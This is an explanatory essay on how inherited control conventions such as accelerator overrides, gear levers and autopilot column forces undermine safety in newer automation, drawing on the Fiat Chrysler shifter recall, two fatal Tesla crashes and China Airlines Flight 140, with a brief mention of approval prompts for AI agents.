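# Legacy interface conventions and how they limit safety design in new AI systems

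## What interface conventions are and why designers keep them

An interface convention is a settled rule about what a control does, which users expect and designers copy from earlier systems. For example, turning a steering wheel clockwise turns a car right, and clicking the cross in the corner of a window closes it. These rules tend to outlive the machines they came from. A car that can steer itself still has pedals, and pressing the accelerator still overrides cruise control. Many airliners that fly most of a route on autopilot still have a yoke in front of each pilot. An AI system that runs commands on someone's computer still receives instructions through a chat window and sometimes stops to show an approve button. Designers based each of these controls on assumptions about what the machine does and what the person can see and decide. If the machine changes but the control doesn't, some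 of those assumptions may stop being true, and a control that once kept people safe can become unreliable without looking any different.

People learn interface conventions rather than having them imposed by the hardware. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1999) gives the scroll bar as an example. To see what lies further down a page, the user drags the bar down and the text moves up, although other arrangements would work equally well. Norman contrasts this kind of cultural constraint with a physical one, such as the edge of the screen, which the cursor cannot cross. Users can ignore a convention, but few do, and Norman describes conventions as "slow to be adopted, and once adopted, slow to go away". He warns that designers who break them run a great risk.

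### The basic terms

An override is a human input that takes precedence over the automation, with or without switching it off. Disengagement is the automation switching off, either entirely or for one function. Cruise control has both. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyses a car in which pressing the accelerator overrides the set speed but leaves cruise control engaged, while pressing the brake disengages it and keeps the set speed in memory.

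A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls and what a given input will do. Andre and Degani give the everyday example of a universal remote that controls the television, stereo, video recorder and cable box. Someone watching a film presses "mute" to take a phone call, and nothing happens because the remote is still in video-recorder mode and the video recorder doesn't respond to that command. This is an example of mode confusion, in which the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. The mode buttons do not stay down and the remote has no display, so the viewer has to remember which mode button was pressed last.

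Degani once briefly lost control of his car because he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. He had sped up from 40 to 60 mph using the accelerator and driven about ten miles before taking an exit ramp, where the cruise control pulled the car forward. No dashboard light showed that the system was engaged, and its switches were in the same position as if he had never set a speed, so even a driver who understood the system's logic perfectly could not have told by looking whether it was engaged.

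Human error alone does not explain such cases. According to the textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the configuration and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different configurations. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA on airline cockpits, Woods and Sarter (1998) found that automation is most likely to surprise crews when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it will do next. Pilots generally noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, which could leave little time to recover.

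The remaining terms come from newer systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. An agent asked to order the ingredients for a recipe runs searches, fills in forms and makes a payment, whereas a chatbot asked for the recipe only returns text. An approval prompt is a dialog that pauses the system until a person allows or refuses its next action, like the box on a phone that asks whether a map app may use the phone's location. Much of the oversight of agents relies on these prompts. Oversight here means a person's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that users have to supervise an agent while getting a job done, and that repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue, a decline in attention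 to what one is approving.

### Why new systems inherit old controls

When Woods and Sarter asked designers why a cockpit had not gone further, the designers named compatibility with the previous design, the supplier's standard designs, cost, time pressure and regulations. Woods and Sarter paraphrased these conversations, and the designers were answering criticism, so the list doesn't show how much each pressure mattered. Woods and Sarter accept that some of these constraints are real and serious.

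Users' habits are the most defensible reason to keep a convention. People who know the old control can use a new machine on the first day. In an emergency they will also reach for the old control whatever the manual says, as drivers would if a designer moved the brake pedal.

Keeping familiar conventions also reduces training costs. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to teach than the airlines had. Some taught crews a basic set of modes and left them to learn the rest in service. Competition pushed airlines to shorten training further, and when teaching improved, they tended to cut hours rather than train pilots better. A cockpit that works like the last one takes less time to teach, so training costs can constrain design, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX.

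Approval rules also give designers a reason to keep conventions, because regulators and testers write requirements around existing controls. If a rule refers to a brake pedal or a gear selector, a car without one is harder to approve, no matter how well the alternative works.

Designers also keep conventions to save money on parts, since a control that a supplier already makes and engineers have already tested costs less than a new one. But cost can also lead designers to drop a convention. The Australian motoring site WhichCar attributes the spread of touchscreens in cars mainly to savings in money and material, because one screen can replace a dashboard full of switches.

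### What automation changes for the person

Inheriting a control can do harm because automation changes the work around it. Automation researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) criticizes a design method based on this belief, in which engineers list what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" and divide the tasks accordingly. The original list, in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, credits people with judgment and improvisation, for example, and machines with speed and routine. Dekker and Woods object that the real effects of automation are qualitative: it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on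 Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) adds that expanding the machine's role also changes how people and machines cooperate. For instance, an autopilot that takes over holding altitude gives the pilot the new job of keeping track of what the autopilot is set to do.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory of which tasks end up with machines, rather than a recipe for engineers. They think the theory is a good one because people do automate the tasks that machines do better. They also note that Fitts and his colleagues hedged the list, since nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. This is a fair defence of Fitts, but it doesn't answer the point about controls. A designer who can correctly predict which tasks the machine will take over still doesn't know whether the old yoke or button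 suits the job that remains.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the job that automation leaves to the human operator. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, started from the designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Automation makes both tasks harder. Manual skill fades without practice, so a once experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time something goes wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Operators also need time to build up a feel for the state of the plant, and those who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour early to do so. Vigilance experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep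 effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The usefulness of a pedal, yoke or stop button therefore depends on how ready the person beside it is to take over. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, where they describe the evidence as still emerging.

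### The Fiat Chrysler gear lever

None of this justifies discarding familiar controls. When Fiat Chrysler dropped part of a convention in the early 2010s, the result was one of the better documented examples of how a convention had contributed to safety.

In an ordinary automatic car, the gear lever stays where the driver puts it, so the driver can tell by touch or at a glance whether the car is in Park. The lever that ZF made for the 2012–14 Dodge Charger and Chrysler 300 and the 2014–15 Jeep Grand Cherokee worked like a joystick, sending the driver's request to the transmission electronically and then springing back to the centre. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described the lever in its *ODI Resume* (2016), a summary report from its defects office, when it widened its investigation in February 2016. The driver had to hold down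 a button on the knob to shift out of Park or Neutral, or from Drive into Reverse or Park. The gear showed only as an illuminated letter on the knob and on a dashboard display. NHTSA's tests found that the lever was unintuitive to operate and gave poor tactile and visual feedback.

The second NHTSA *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the case in June, observed that the lever looked familiar but moved in an unfamiliar way, so drivers needed extra time to check the gear letter, which some did not take. Interviews with owners found that some drivers had meant to leave the engine idling in Park but got out when the car was not in Park. Others had pressed the stop button and thought the engine was off, but the software would not shut it down outside Park. Fiat Chrysler intended the running engine as a reminder, but it idled too quietly for many people to notice. In a car with a metal key, an interlock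 can hold the key in the ignition until the lever reaches Park, but these cars had electronic keys, so that older safeguard was unavailable. A driver who tried to shift into Park while rolling faster than 1.2 mph could end up in Neutral. Opening the door set off a chime and a warning message, but Fiat Chrysler conceded that its safeguards had not stopped some drivers from getting out.

By the time it closed the case, NHTSA had counted 686 complaints, 266 crashes and 68 injuries. The February report had already listed three fractured pelvises and a ruptured bladder. The count included no deaths, though the regulator noted that a fatal incident involving a recalled Grand Cherokee in California that June might be related. The recall covered 811,586 vehicles in the United States, and Fortune (2016) puts the total at more than 1.1 million.

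Publicity probably accounts for part of the rise in complaints, which had more than doubled since February. NHTSA wrote that the design led to higher rates of error and of rollaway, but gave no rates. The figures still show how easily such a fault can get through testing. They come to fewer than one complaint per thousand cars, and a trial with three to five users, which Norman considers enough for most purposes, could miss a rollaway that rare.

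The company and the regulator drew different lessons. FCA US (2018), Fiat Chrysler's American company, wrote in its chronology of the recall that neither side had found a mechanical or electronic defect in the lever. It attributed the problem to the driver's decision to get out without confirming Park or setting the parking brake. NHTSA pointed to 1995 design guidelines that the lever appeared to violate, including that controls should work the way people expect and that the operations most important for safety should be the easiest. Both can be right about the facts, since the lever did what its engineers had built it to do. "Performed as designed" is the first item in Woods and Sarter's collection of things designers say after a breakdown between people and automation. They think it misses the point, because person and machine have to work as one system. NHTSA has the better argument, since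 drivers did not become careless in the model years when the lever changed.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) lists Fitts's main remedies for human unreliability as training, design and automation, and Fiat Chrysler tried all three. Owners first got a letter and a reference card telling them to look for the P and apply the parking brake. Newer cars got a lever that stays in the selected position. Recalled cars got software called Auto Park, which shifts into Park by itself if the car is nearly stationary, the driver has unbuckled, the door is open and nobody is pressing the brake. With the new software, pressing the stop button at 1.2 mph or less also puts the car in Park and shuts off the engine, as drivers had believed it already did. In December 2016, Fortune reported, NHTSA opened an investigation into another unfamiliar selector, the rotary gear dial in about 1 million Ram pickups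 and Dodge Durangos, after reports of 25 crashes and nine injuries.

### Physical controls in Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings

Testers have since begun to reward familiar controls directly. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their star ratings, changed its scoring in January 2026, and its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) sets aside 5 points for controls. One point goes to cars in which the indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency-call button and horn all have a physical control in the expected location. A control counts as physical if it moves, gives the driver a feeling of movement, and can be found by touch with little or no time looking away from the road. Euro NCAP may accept a control without moving parts if it meets the other conditions and responds whatever the state of the driver's fingers. Manual wiper settings, full beam and cruise-control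 speed settings must meet the same standard to earn their own points. Volume and temperature controls may be on a touchscreen if the touch targets are always accessible, large enough and far enough apart.

The incentive is mild. Driver monitoring takes 25 of the 30 points in the same protocol, and the protocol feeds into only one of four stages, each scored out of 100. *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026* (Sur, 2025) reports that five stars will be harder to achieve without the physical controls, but still possible. The stated grounds are also modest. In announcing the change, Euro NCAP (2025) cited consumer feedback suggesting that physical buttons can reduce distraction.

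The Chrysler lever would probably have passed the protocol as worded. It moved, it sat where drivers expected a gear lever, and drivers could find it without looking. The protocol does not require a gear selector to stay in the position the driver chose, and Fiat Chrysler had dropped that part of the convention.

Designers need to examine more than a familiar control's place and feel. They also need to ask what assumptions about the machine and the person it relies on, and which of those failed. An ordinary gear lever relies on the assumptions that its position matches the gear and that a driver can check that position by hand. In the recalled cars, the assumption about the machine failed. Drivers could still find the lever by hand, but its position no longer corresponded to the gear.

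## The cruise-control override rule and two fatal Tesla crashes

Braking cancels ordinary cruise control, but pressing the accelerator only overrides it until the driver releases the pedal and the car slows to the set speed. A driver can therefore speed up to overtake a lorry and pull back in without touching the cruise-control switches.

This was a good rule when cruise control only held the car's speed. The driver still had to steer, and nobody steers for long without looking at the road, so a driver pressing the accelerator could almost always see where the car was going. Pressing the pedal also didn't remove any protection, because cruise control had never braked for anything. The rule had a flaw even then, as Degani discovered on his exit ramp, but he was at least steering when the car pulled forward.

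### ISO 15622 and adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control can also brake to keep a distance from the vehicle in front. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets requirements for it in standard 15622, whose current edition is *Intelligent transport systems* (2018).

The standard's requirements for driver intervention keep the old rule. Braking by the driver has to deactivate the system, at least when the driver demands more braking than the system is applying. The engine has to follow the driver's or the system's power demand, whichever is larger. If the driver's is larger, the system has to release its own brakes immediately. This makes sense, since a driver trying to accelerate out of the way doesn't need the brakes working against the engine. But pressing the accelerator now also suspends automatic braking, a protection the old cruise control never offered.

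ISO describes adaptive cruise control as fundamentally a system for highways closed to pedestrians. Its standard does not require the system to react to stationary or slow-moving objects, which leaves them to the driver. "Slow-moving" means below 1 metre per second or 10% of the car's speed, whichever is greater. For a car doing 62 mph, that exempts anything travelling at less than about 6 mph. A system could therefore meet the standard and still drive into a parked car. A draft fourth edition of *Intelligent transport systems*, which will replace the 2018 text, is with ISO's members for comment.

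### What the driver's inputs do in a Tesla

Autopilot, the driver-assistance package in the 2019 Tesla Model S, combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. The car also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

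The clearest account of what the accelerator did is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. This ruling in the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash separates the undisputed facts from the disputed ones. The table's entries for the brake and steering wheel come from Tesla's owner's manuals, as does the list of inputs that stop emergency braking.

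| Driver's input | Speed control | Automatic steering | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Switches off | Switches off | Pressing and releasing the pedal ends automatic braking |
| Accelerator, pressed lightly (Key Largo) | Driver's speed overrides the set speed, which resumes on release. After six seconds a message warns that cruise control will not brake | Stays on | Disputed in court |
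| Accelerator, pressed hard | Driver's speed overrides the set speed | Depends on the system; not yet established for the Katy crash | Hard acceleration ends automatic braking |
| Steering wheel | Stays on | Switches off | A sharp turn ends automatic braking |

Only the brake returns full control to the driver. If the driver turns the wheel, the car still controls its own speed. If the driver presses the accelerator lightly, the car keeps steering but no longer brakes for traffic under cruise control. In both cases one function stops while the others keep working, as happened with the autothrottle on Asiana Flight 214.

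### Key Largo, April 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, on a 100-mile trip he made two or three times a week. The road has two lanes, no central divider and almost no lighting, and it ended ahead of him at a T-junction with a stop sign. He had Autopilot on, but the cruise control would not go above 45 mph because the road was not a highway, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph.

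The car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. According to the timestamps in the court's order, it crashed about 66 seconds later. McGee kept his foot on the accelerator that whole time while the car steered, "as designed". Before the crash, he dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it.

The car detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It sounded no warning and did not brake. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before the impact, about 150 feet away, for no recorded reason. It gave a visual alert when it did so. The car hit the side of the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee accepted that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet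 away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.

Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged with the accelerator pressed to 20% of its travel, that McGee never pressed it further, and that he had overridden the 45 mph limit. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled emergency braking and the rest of the automatic speed control. If two legal teams with experts and the car's logs could not settle this, a driver on a dark road had little chance of working it out from one dashboard message.

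McGee told the police that he had "been using cruise control". He testified that he knew the car would not stop for signs or lights and that watching for them was his job, but that he thought it would stop for a parked car. He had strong reason to remember trusting the car, because he was explaining a death he had helped to cause. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had made a similar claim in 2016. Musk said the car would brake for anything dense in its path, probably more effectively with Autopilot on than off, though there is no evidence that McGee heard him say so.

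### The verdict and Tesla's appeal

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo settled separately with McGee and sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was a little over $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had rejected the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

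Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that the case was unusual. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Tesla faced a large award here because the victims were bystanders.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, checked their attention poorly, gave inadequate warnings, and built a car that detected the Tahoe without reacting to it. Marquette's account treats the first two claims as the main ones. The jury did not rule that a car must brake while its driver is pressing the accelerator.

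Tesla's (2025) motion to overturn the verdict relied mainly on the override rule. It argued that "no other car in existence" would have stopped with the driver "telling it to 'go'". Tesla's argument about emergency braking is well supported. In 2019 these systems reacted to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, but the Tahoe stood side-on beyond the end of the road. The car had detected it only in "shadow mode", a background process that collected data for future features and could neither brake nor steer. Tesla added that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and perhaps rear-end collisions. Even Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' engineering expert, never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have triggered.

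Tesla's defence is weaker on who was in control. Tesla maintained that "the car wasn't driving itself" in the last moments because McGee had overridden cruise control and had his hands on the wheel. Yet both sides had agreed that the car was still steering. Tesla's reasoning depends on the old assumption that a person pressing the accelerator is driving the car. McGee's foot controlled the speed, but it didn't show where he was looking. Ordinarily the car would have drifted out of its lane and alerted him, but the automatic steering kept it in the lane.

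Under the test the court applied before trial, the plaintiffs could win by showing that a reasonable consumer would have expected the car to sound a warning or brake in time. They did not need to find another car that would have stopped. Tesla replied that Florida law also tells juries to consider the state of the art when the car was built, and that nobody can reasonably expect what no car can do. That argument is fair for braking but weaker for warnings, which take no authority away from the driver, although federal testers at the time did not want cars to warn about vehicles outside the lane.

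Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a report by the American site Electrek. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, cutting them from $200 million to about $127 million. The appeal was still pending later that month.

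### Steering torque as a measure of attention

Tesla's check on the driver relied on another assumption from hand-steered cars. When a person steers, turning force, or torque, on the wheel is a reasonable sign that they are watching the road. Autopilot also used torque to check whether the driver was paying attention. If it detected no hand on the wheel, the car displayed a reminder and then sounded a series of chimes. After three warnings, a "strikeout" switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive.

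Once the car steers itself, however, a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without watching the road, so torque doesn't measure attention. Tesla reported that the car had detected McGee's hands continuously for the last 20 seconds, over more than a third of a mile. He was feeling around on the floor for a phone for at least part of that time, but Tesla offered the detection as proof that he was in control.

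The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order design changes, had made this criticism before McGee bought his car. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, it called steering torque a poor measure of whether a driver was engaged, because driving is a visual task and people can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It recommended that six manufacturers restrict automated systems to the conditions they were designed for and find a more effective way to sense engagement. According to the court's order, Tesla did not respond.

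Torque sensing did catch McGee often. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, roughly one on every long trip, including one earlier on the day of the crash. They changed very little, because he would pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot, on average two and a half minutes after losing it. The lockout lasted until the end of the drive, and the car treated a shift into Park as the end of the drive. That is usually sensible, but it let McGee clear the lockout and continue his trip.

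NHTSA later found that Autopilot had a lot of control over the car but only weak checks on the driver. It also thought the name "Autopilot" led people to expect too much. Tesla responded with a recall. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the remedy was good enough, citing 20 further crashes.

A camera pointed at the driver could have detected McGee's head going down, but whether that would have saved Benavides Leon is uncertain. Tesla argues that only four car models had such cameras in 2019 and that wheel sensing was the best industry practice for systems that required hands on the wheel. It also says that any claim that a camera would have made McGee look up is speculation. That doubt seems reasonable, given how many chimes he had already heard. Moore focused more on the penalty. He argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have either kept Autopilot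 off that day or frightened McGee into paying attention. He admitted that he could not be certain, since earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later ones. His evidence for the deterrent effect was also thin, mostly conversations with other Tesla owners. But Tesla has since adopted a seven-day suspension, and the court doubted that it had done so without expecting some benefit.

### Katy, June 2026

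On 19 June 2026 a 2025 Tesla Model 3 left a residential road in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver, Michael Butler, had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can obey traffic signals and change lanes but requires an attentive driver.

The NTSB released preliminary findings in July, based on data recovered from the car. Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, that Butler had engaged the system and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. These findings match what Tesla's head of AI software had posted on X the month before.

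Butler said that the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict the data, because he had switched the system on, and a driver who overrides one function may well believe that the system is still driving.

The data show the position of the pedal but not the reason for it. Butler might have meant to accelerate, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. The preliminary findings also do not establish what the car was still controlling after he pressed the accelerator, or whether it had detected the end of the road. Butler's override began seconds before the crash, according to documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), whereas McGee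 had been overriding his cruise control for more than a minute.

Police arrested Butler for manslaughter on 1 July. By mid-July, he had not entered a plea, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA was running its own investigation. Avila's family has sued both Tesla and Butler (ABC13 Houston, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*, 2026).

### When a car should refuse the pedal

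Two days before the Key Largo crash, Musk argued for removing the override altogether. He said that lifts once had operators who worked a lever to move between floors, and that now lifts stop by themselves, a person with a lever would only make them more dangerous. He expected cars to reach that point within about a year. In court, Tesla's lawyers defended nearly the opposite principle, that drivers should have the final say over their cars and the responsibility that comes with it. Both positions are coherent, but they suit different machines. Because a lift runs in a shaft, its passengers never have information about the route that its control system lacks. A driver may have noticed a danger that the car's system has missed, such as a lorry about to hit the car from behind.

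Some cars already override the accelerator in one narrow situation. A driver who is parking means to brake, hits the accelerator by mistake, and presses harder when the car jumps forward. Pedal-error systems use sensors to detect a wall or another vehicle close by. If the driver then presses the accelerator hard, the system cuts the power and may apply the brakes. Tesla's version, Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, works at low speed and can keep a car from accelerating into a garage door, for example.

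In November 2024 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on these systems, under the name Acceleration Control for Pedal Error. It concerns a car that is standing still with an obstacle just ahead. Refusing to accelerate is easiest to justify in this situation, since hardly anyone wants to accelerate hard into a wall from a few feet away, and a wrong refusal usually delays the driver only a moment. The regulation would not have covered either crash, because both cars were already moving fast.

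Mistakes at higher speeds do more harm. A car that wrongly cuts power halfway across a junction or railway crossing leaves its occupants in the path of traffic or a train. If it wrongly brakes at 60 mph, the car behind may hit it. Drivers who experience such mistakes will also trust the system less, or switch it off. UN rules protect the driver's power to override for similar reasons, so any refusal of an override has to be a well-defined exception.

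The Katy crash makes a better case for extending that exception. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) treats the driver's full acceleration as the central fact and the car's response as secondary, but it also asks whether the car should have cut power once it left the road. That seems a reasonable requirement, since a driver gains very little from full power on a lawn. A car could also limit its acceleration earlier, when a driver floors the pedal on a 30 mph street, without taking away the ability to move. This matters because a car at 70 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 30. Whether such a limit would have saved Avila depends on how much time and distance it had to take effect, which investigators have not yet reported.

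At Key Largo, McGee was pressing the accelerator lightly, for an ordinary reason, and the problem was that the car kept steering for him while he did. Tesla could have kept the accelerator rule and made Autosteer unavailable on that road. The car had already identified the type of road, since it had applied the 45 mph limit, and Tesla's own manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads. McGee would then have had to steer by hand, which is the condition the accelerator rule was made for. Moore thought this would probably have kept his attention on the road. Tesla answered that only one car on the market in 2019, the hands-free Cadillac CT6, restricted its system this way, while more than 70 other models with driver assistance did not. The restriction might not have been enough, since drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, as Moore conceded.

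Another possibility is to treat long overrides differently from short ones, since overtaking rarely takes a minute. The car was already timing McGee's override, because it waited six seconds before displaying its message. It could have used the same timer to require proof that he was watching the road, and slowed down with the steering still on if he gave none. Switching off the steering, as the brake does, would have been dangerous while he was reaching for the floor. The request would also have to be audible, because he could not have seen a dashboard message from there.

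## Pilots pushing against the autopilot: China Airlines Flight 140

An airliner pilot can override an autopilot by pushing or pulling the control column, much as a driver overrides cruise control by pressing a pedal. Pushing the column forward lowers the nose. Pilots learn this in small aircraft, long before they fly with an autopilot, and many expect a firm push to overpower the autopilot or switch it off. On the Airbus A300-600, a twin-engine airliner of the 1980s, a firm push switched the autopilot off in most modes but not all.

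Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower the nose. The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the back, and the elevators are hinged flaps along its rear edge. The column moves the elevators. The whole stabilizer also tilts, and pilots use this to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that nobody has to keep pressing on the column. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so tilting the stabilizer by one degree has a much larger effect than moving the elevators by the same amount.

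A pilot flying by hand trims the stabilizer with a switch on the control wheel. That switch does nothing when the autopilot is on. The autopilot moves the elevators for immediate corrections, and an automatic system trims the stabilizer to match.

In a go-around, the crew abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. On the A300-600, a pilot starts one with a small "go lever" just below the knob of each thrust lever. The go lever selects go-around mode, which increases thrust and sets up a climb. If the autopilot is on, it flies that climb.

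### What a push on the column did

The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on the crash of Flight 140 reprints the relevant pages of the flight manual. In most modes, a force of more than about 15 kg on the control column switched this aircraft's autopilot off. While the autopilot was lining up with the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, a pilot could also assist it by pressing on the column, and it resumed control when the pilot let go. Airbus called this "supervisory override".

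In go-around mode and the last stage of an automatic landing, pilots could not switch the autopilot off by applying force to the controls. A push of about 20 kg disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevators and let the pilot move them, but the autopilot stayed on and the automatic trim kept working. If the pilot held the nose down during a go-around, the trim tilted the stabilizer to raise the nose again.

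Airbus provided this override to let pilots overpower a faulty autopilot. Using it for a second or two is reasonable, but a pilot who keeps pushing will drive the stabilizer towards its limit. From January 1991 the manual carried a caution about this. The Commission thought pilots could read the manual as both recommending and forbidding the override, because the manual didn't say when to use it.

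The captain of Flight 140 had flown two versions of the Boeing 747. The Commission thought his 747 experience, or the A300's own supervisory override, might have led him to believe he could overpower the autopilot throughout an approach.

### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

Flight 140 left Taipei for Nagoya with 256 passengers and 15 crew. The first officer was flying the approach by hand, at night but in good visibility. At 20:14:05 local time he accidentally triggered a go lever. The go lever moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers do when gripping the thrust lever, and the Commission counted this design among the causes. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path.

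The captain noticed within seconds and told him to "disengage it", most likely meaning go-around mode. Pressing the landing-mode button does not cancel go-around mode. The pilot first has to select other modes for both the vertical path and the heading. The Commission estimated that the crew had used only the landing-mode button.

Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. Neither pilot mentioned it on the voice recording, and investigators could not establish who did it. The investigators thought the crew probably wanted help getting back to the descent path. But go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots started a climb while the first officer was pushing the nose down.

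| Local time | Altitude | Stabilizer, nose up | Elevators, nose down | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 ft | 5.3° | 0–1° | First officer triggers the go lever |
| 20:14:18 | 1,040 ft | 5.3° | 3.5° | A pilot switches on both autopilots |
| About 20:14:36 | 880 ft | 12.3° | 8.5° | Stabilizer nears its nose-up limit |
| 20:14:57 | 570 ft | 12.3° | 9.9° | Stall protection adds full thrust |
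| 20:15:11 | 600 ft | 12.3° | Near the limit | Captain decides to go around |

At first the push seemed to work. The first officer also reduced thrust, and the aircraft began to descend again. The captain told him to keep pushing and twice pointed out that they were in go-around mode. The recorder picked up three sounds, probably the first officer pressing the trim switch to relieve the load on the column. The switch had no effect while the autopilots were on.

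At 20:14:49 he switched both autopilots off. By then the stabilizer was almost fully nose-up, and it stayed there. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." As the aircraft slowed and pitched up, an automatic stall-protection system called alpha floor increased thrust to full. Because an A300's engines hang below the wings, the added thrust pushed the nose up further.

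The captain took over at 20:15:03, pushed the column fully forward and reduced thrust, but the aircraft kept climbing. Eight seconds later he gave up on the landing and added thrust to go around. The nose rose to more than 52° above the horizon. The captain used the trim switch only in short bursts, which suggested to the Commission that he never realised where the stabilizer was. The aircraft stalled, fell from about 1,730 feet and hit the ground near the end of the runway at 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer's slip. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board and seriously injured the other seven, all passengers.

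### Interflug over Moscow, and two other warnings

Three other crews had already pushed against an Airbus autopilot in this way. In the most dramatic case, on 11 February 1991, air traffic control told the crew of an A310 from the East German airline Interflug to go around while approaching Moscow. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column to soften the climb while the autopilot was flying. The elevators moved to 14° nose-down and the stabilizer to 12° nose-up.

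Near the altitude the crew had selected for the go-around, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off. In that mode, unlike in the previous one, force on the column disconnected the autopilot. The pilot was still pushing, so the autopilot disconnected and left the stabilizer where it was. The crew believed the autopilot was still on, an example of the mode confusion that researchers were then studying in cockpits.

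The aircraft pitched up to 88°, slowed to 30 knots and stalled. It climbed and fell four times, reaching 11,755 feet, before the crew reduced thrust and unintentionally trimmed the nose down. All 109 people on board were unhurt.

An incident at Helsinki in January 1989 was even more like Flight 140. The captain of an older A300 accidentally triggered the go levers at 860 feet, then pushed against the autopilot to spare his passengers an abrupt climb. The nose reached 35.5° and the speed dropped to 94 knots, but the crew recovered by trimming manually. In the earliest case, in March 1985, the crew of an A300-600 apparently thought the autopilot was off and pushed against it while it was holding an altitude. The nose rose to 24°. The captain eventually trimmed manually, which switched the autopilot off.

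### The modification Airbus offered

After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed the change that let pilots disconnect the autopilot with 15 kg of force. The French authorities approved it in 1988, and Flight 140's aircraft had it from the factory. But it did not work in go-around mode, where the Helsinki and Moscow crews later got into trouble.

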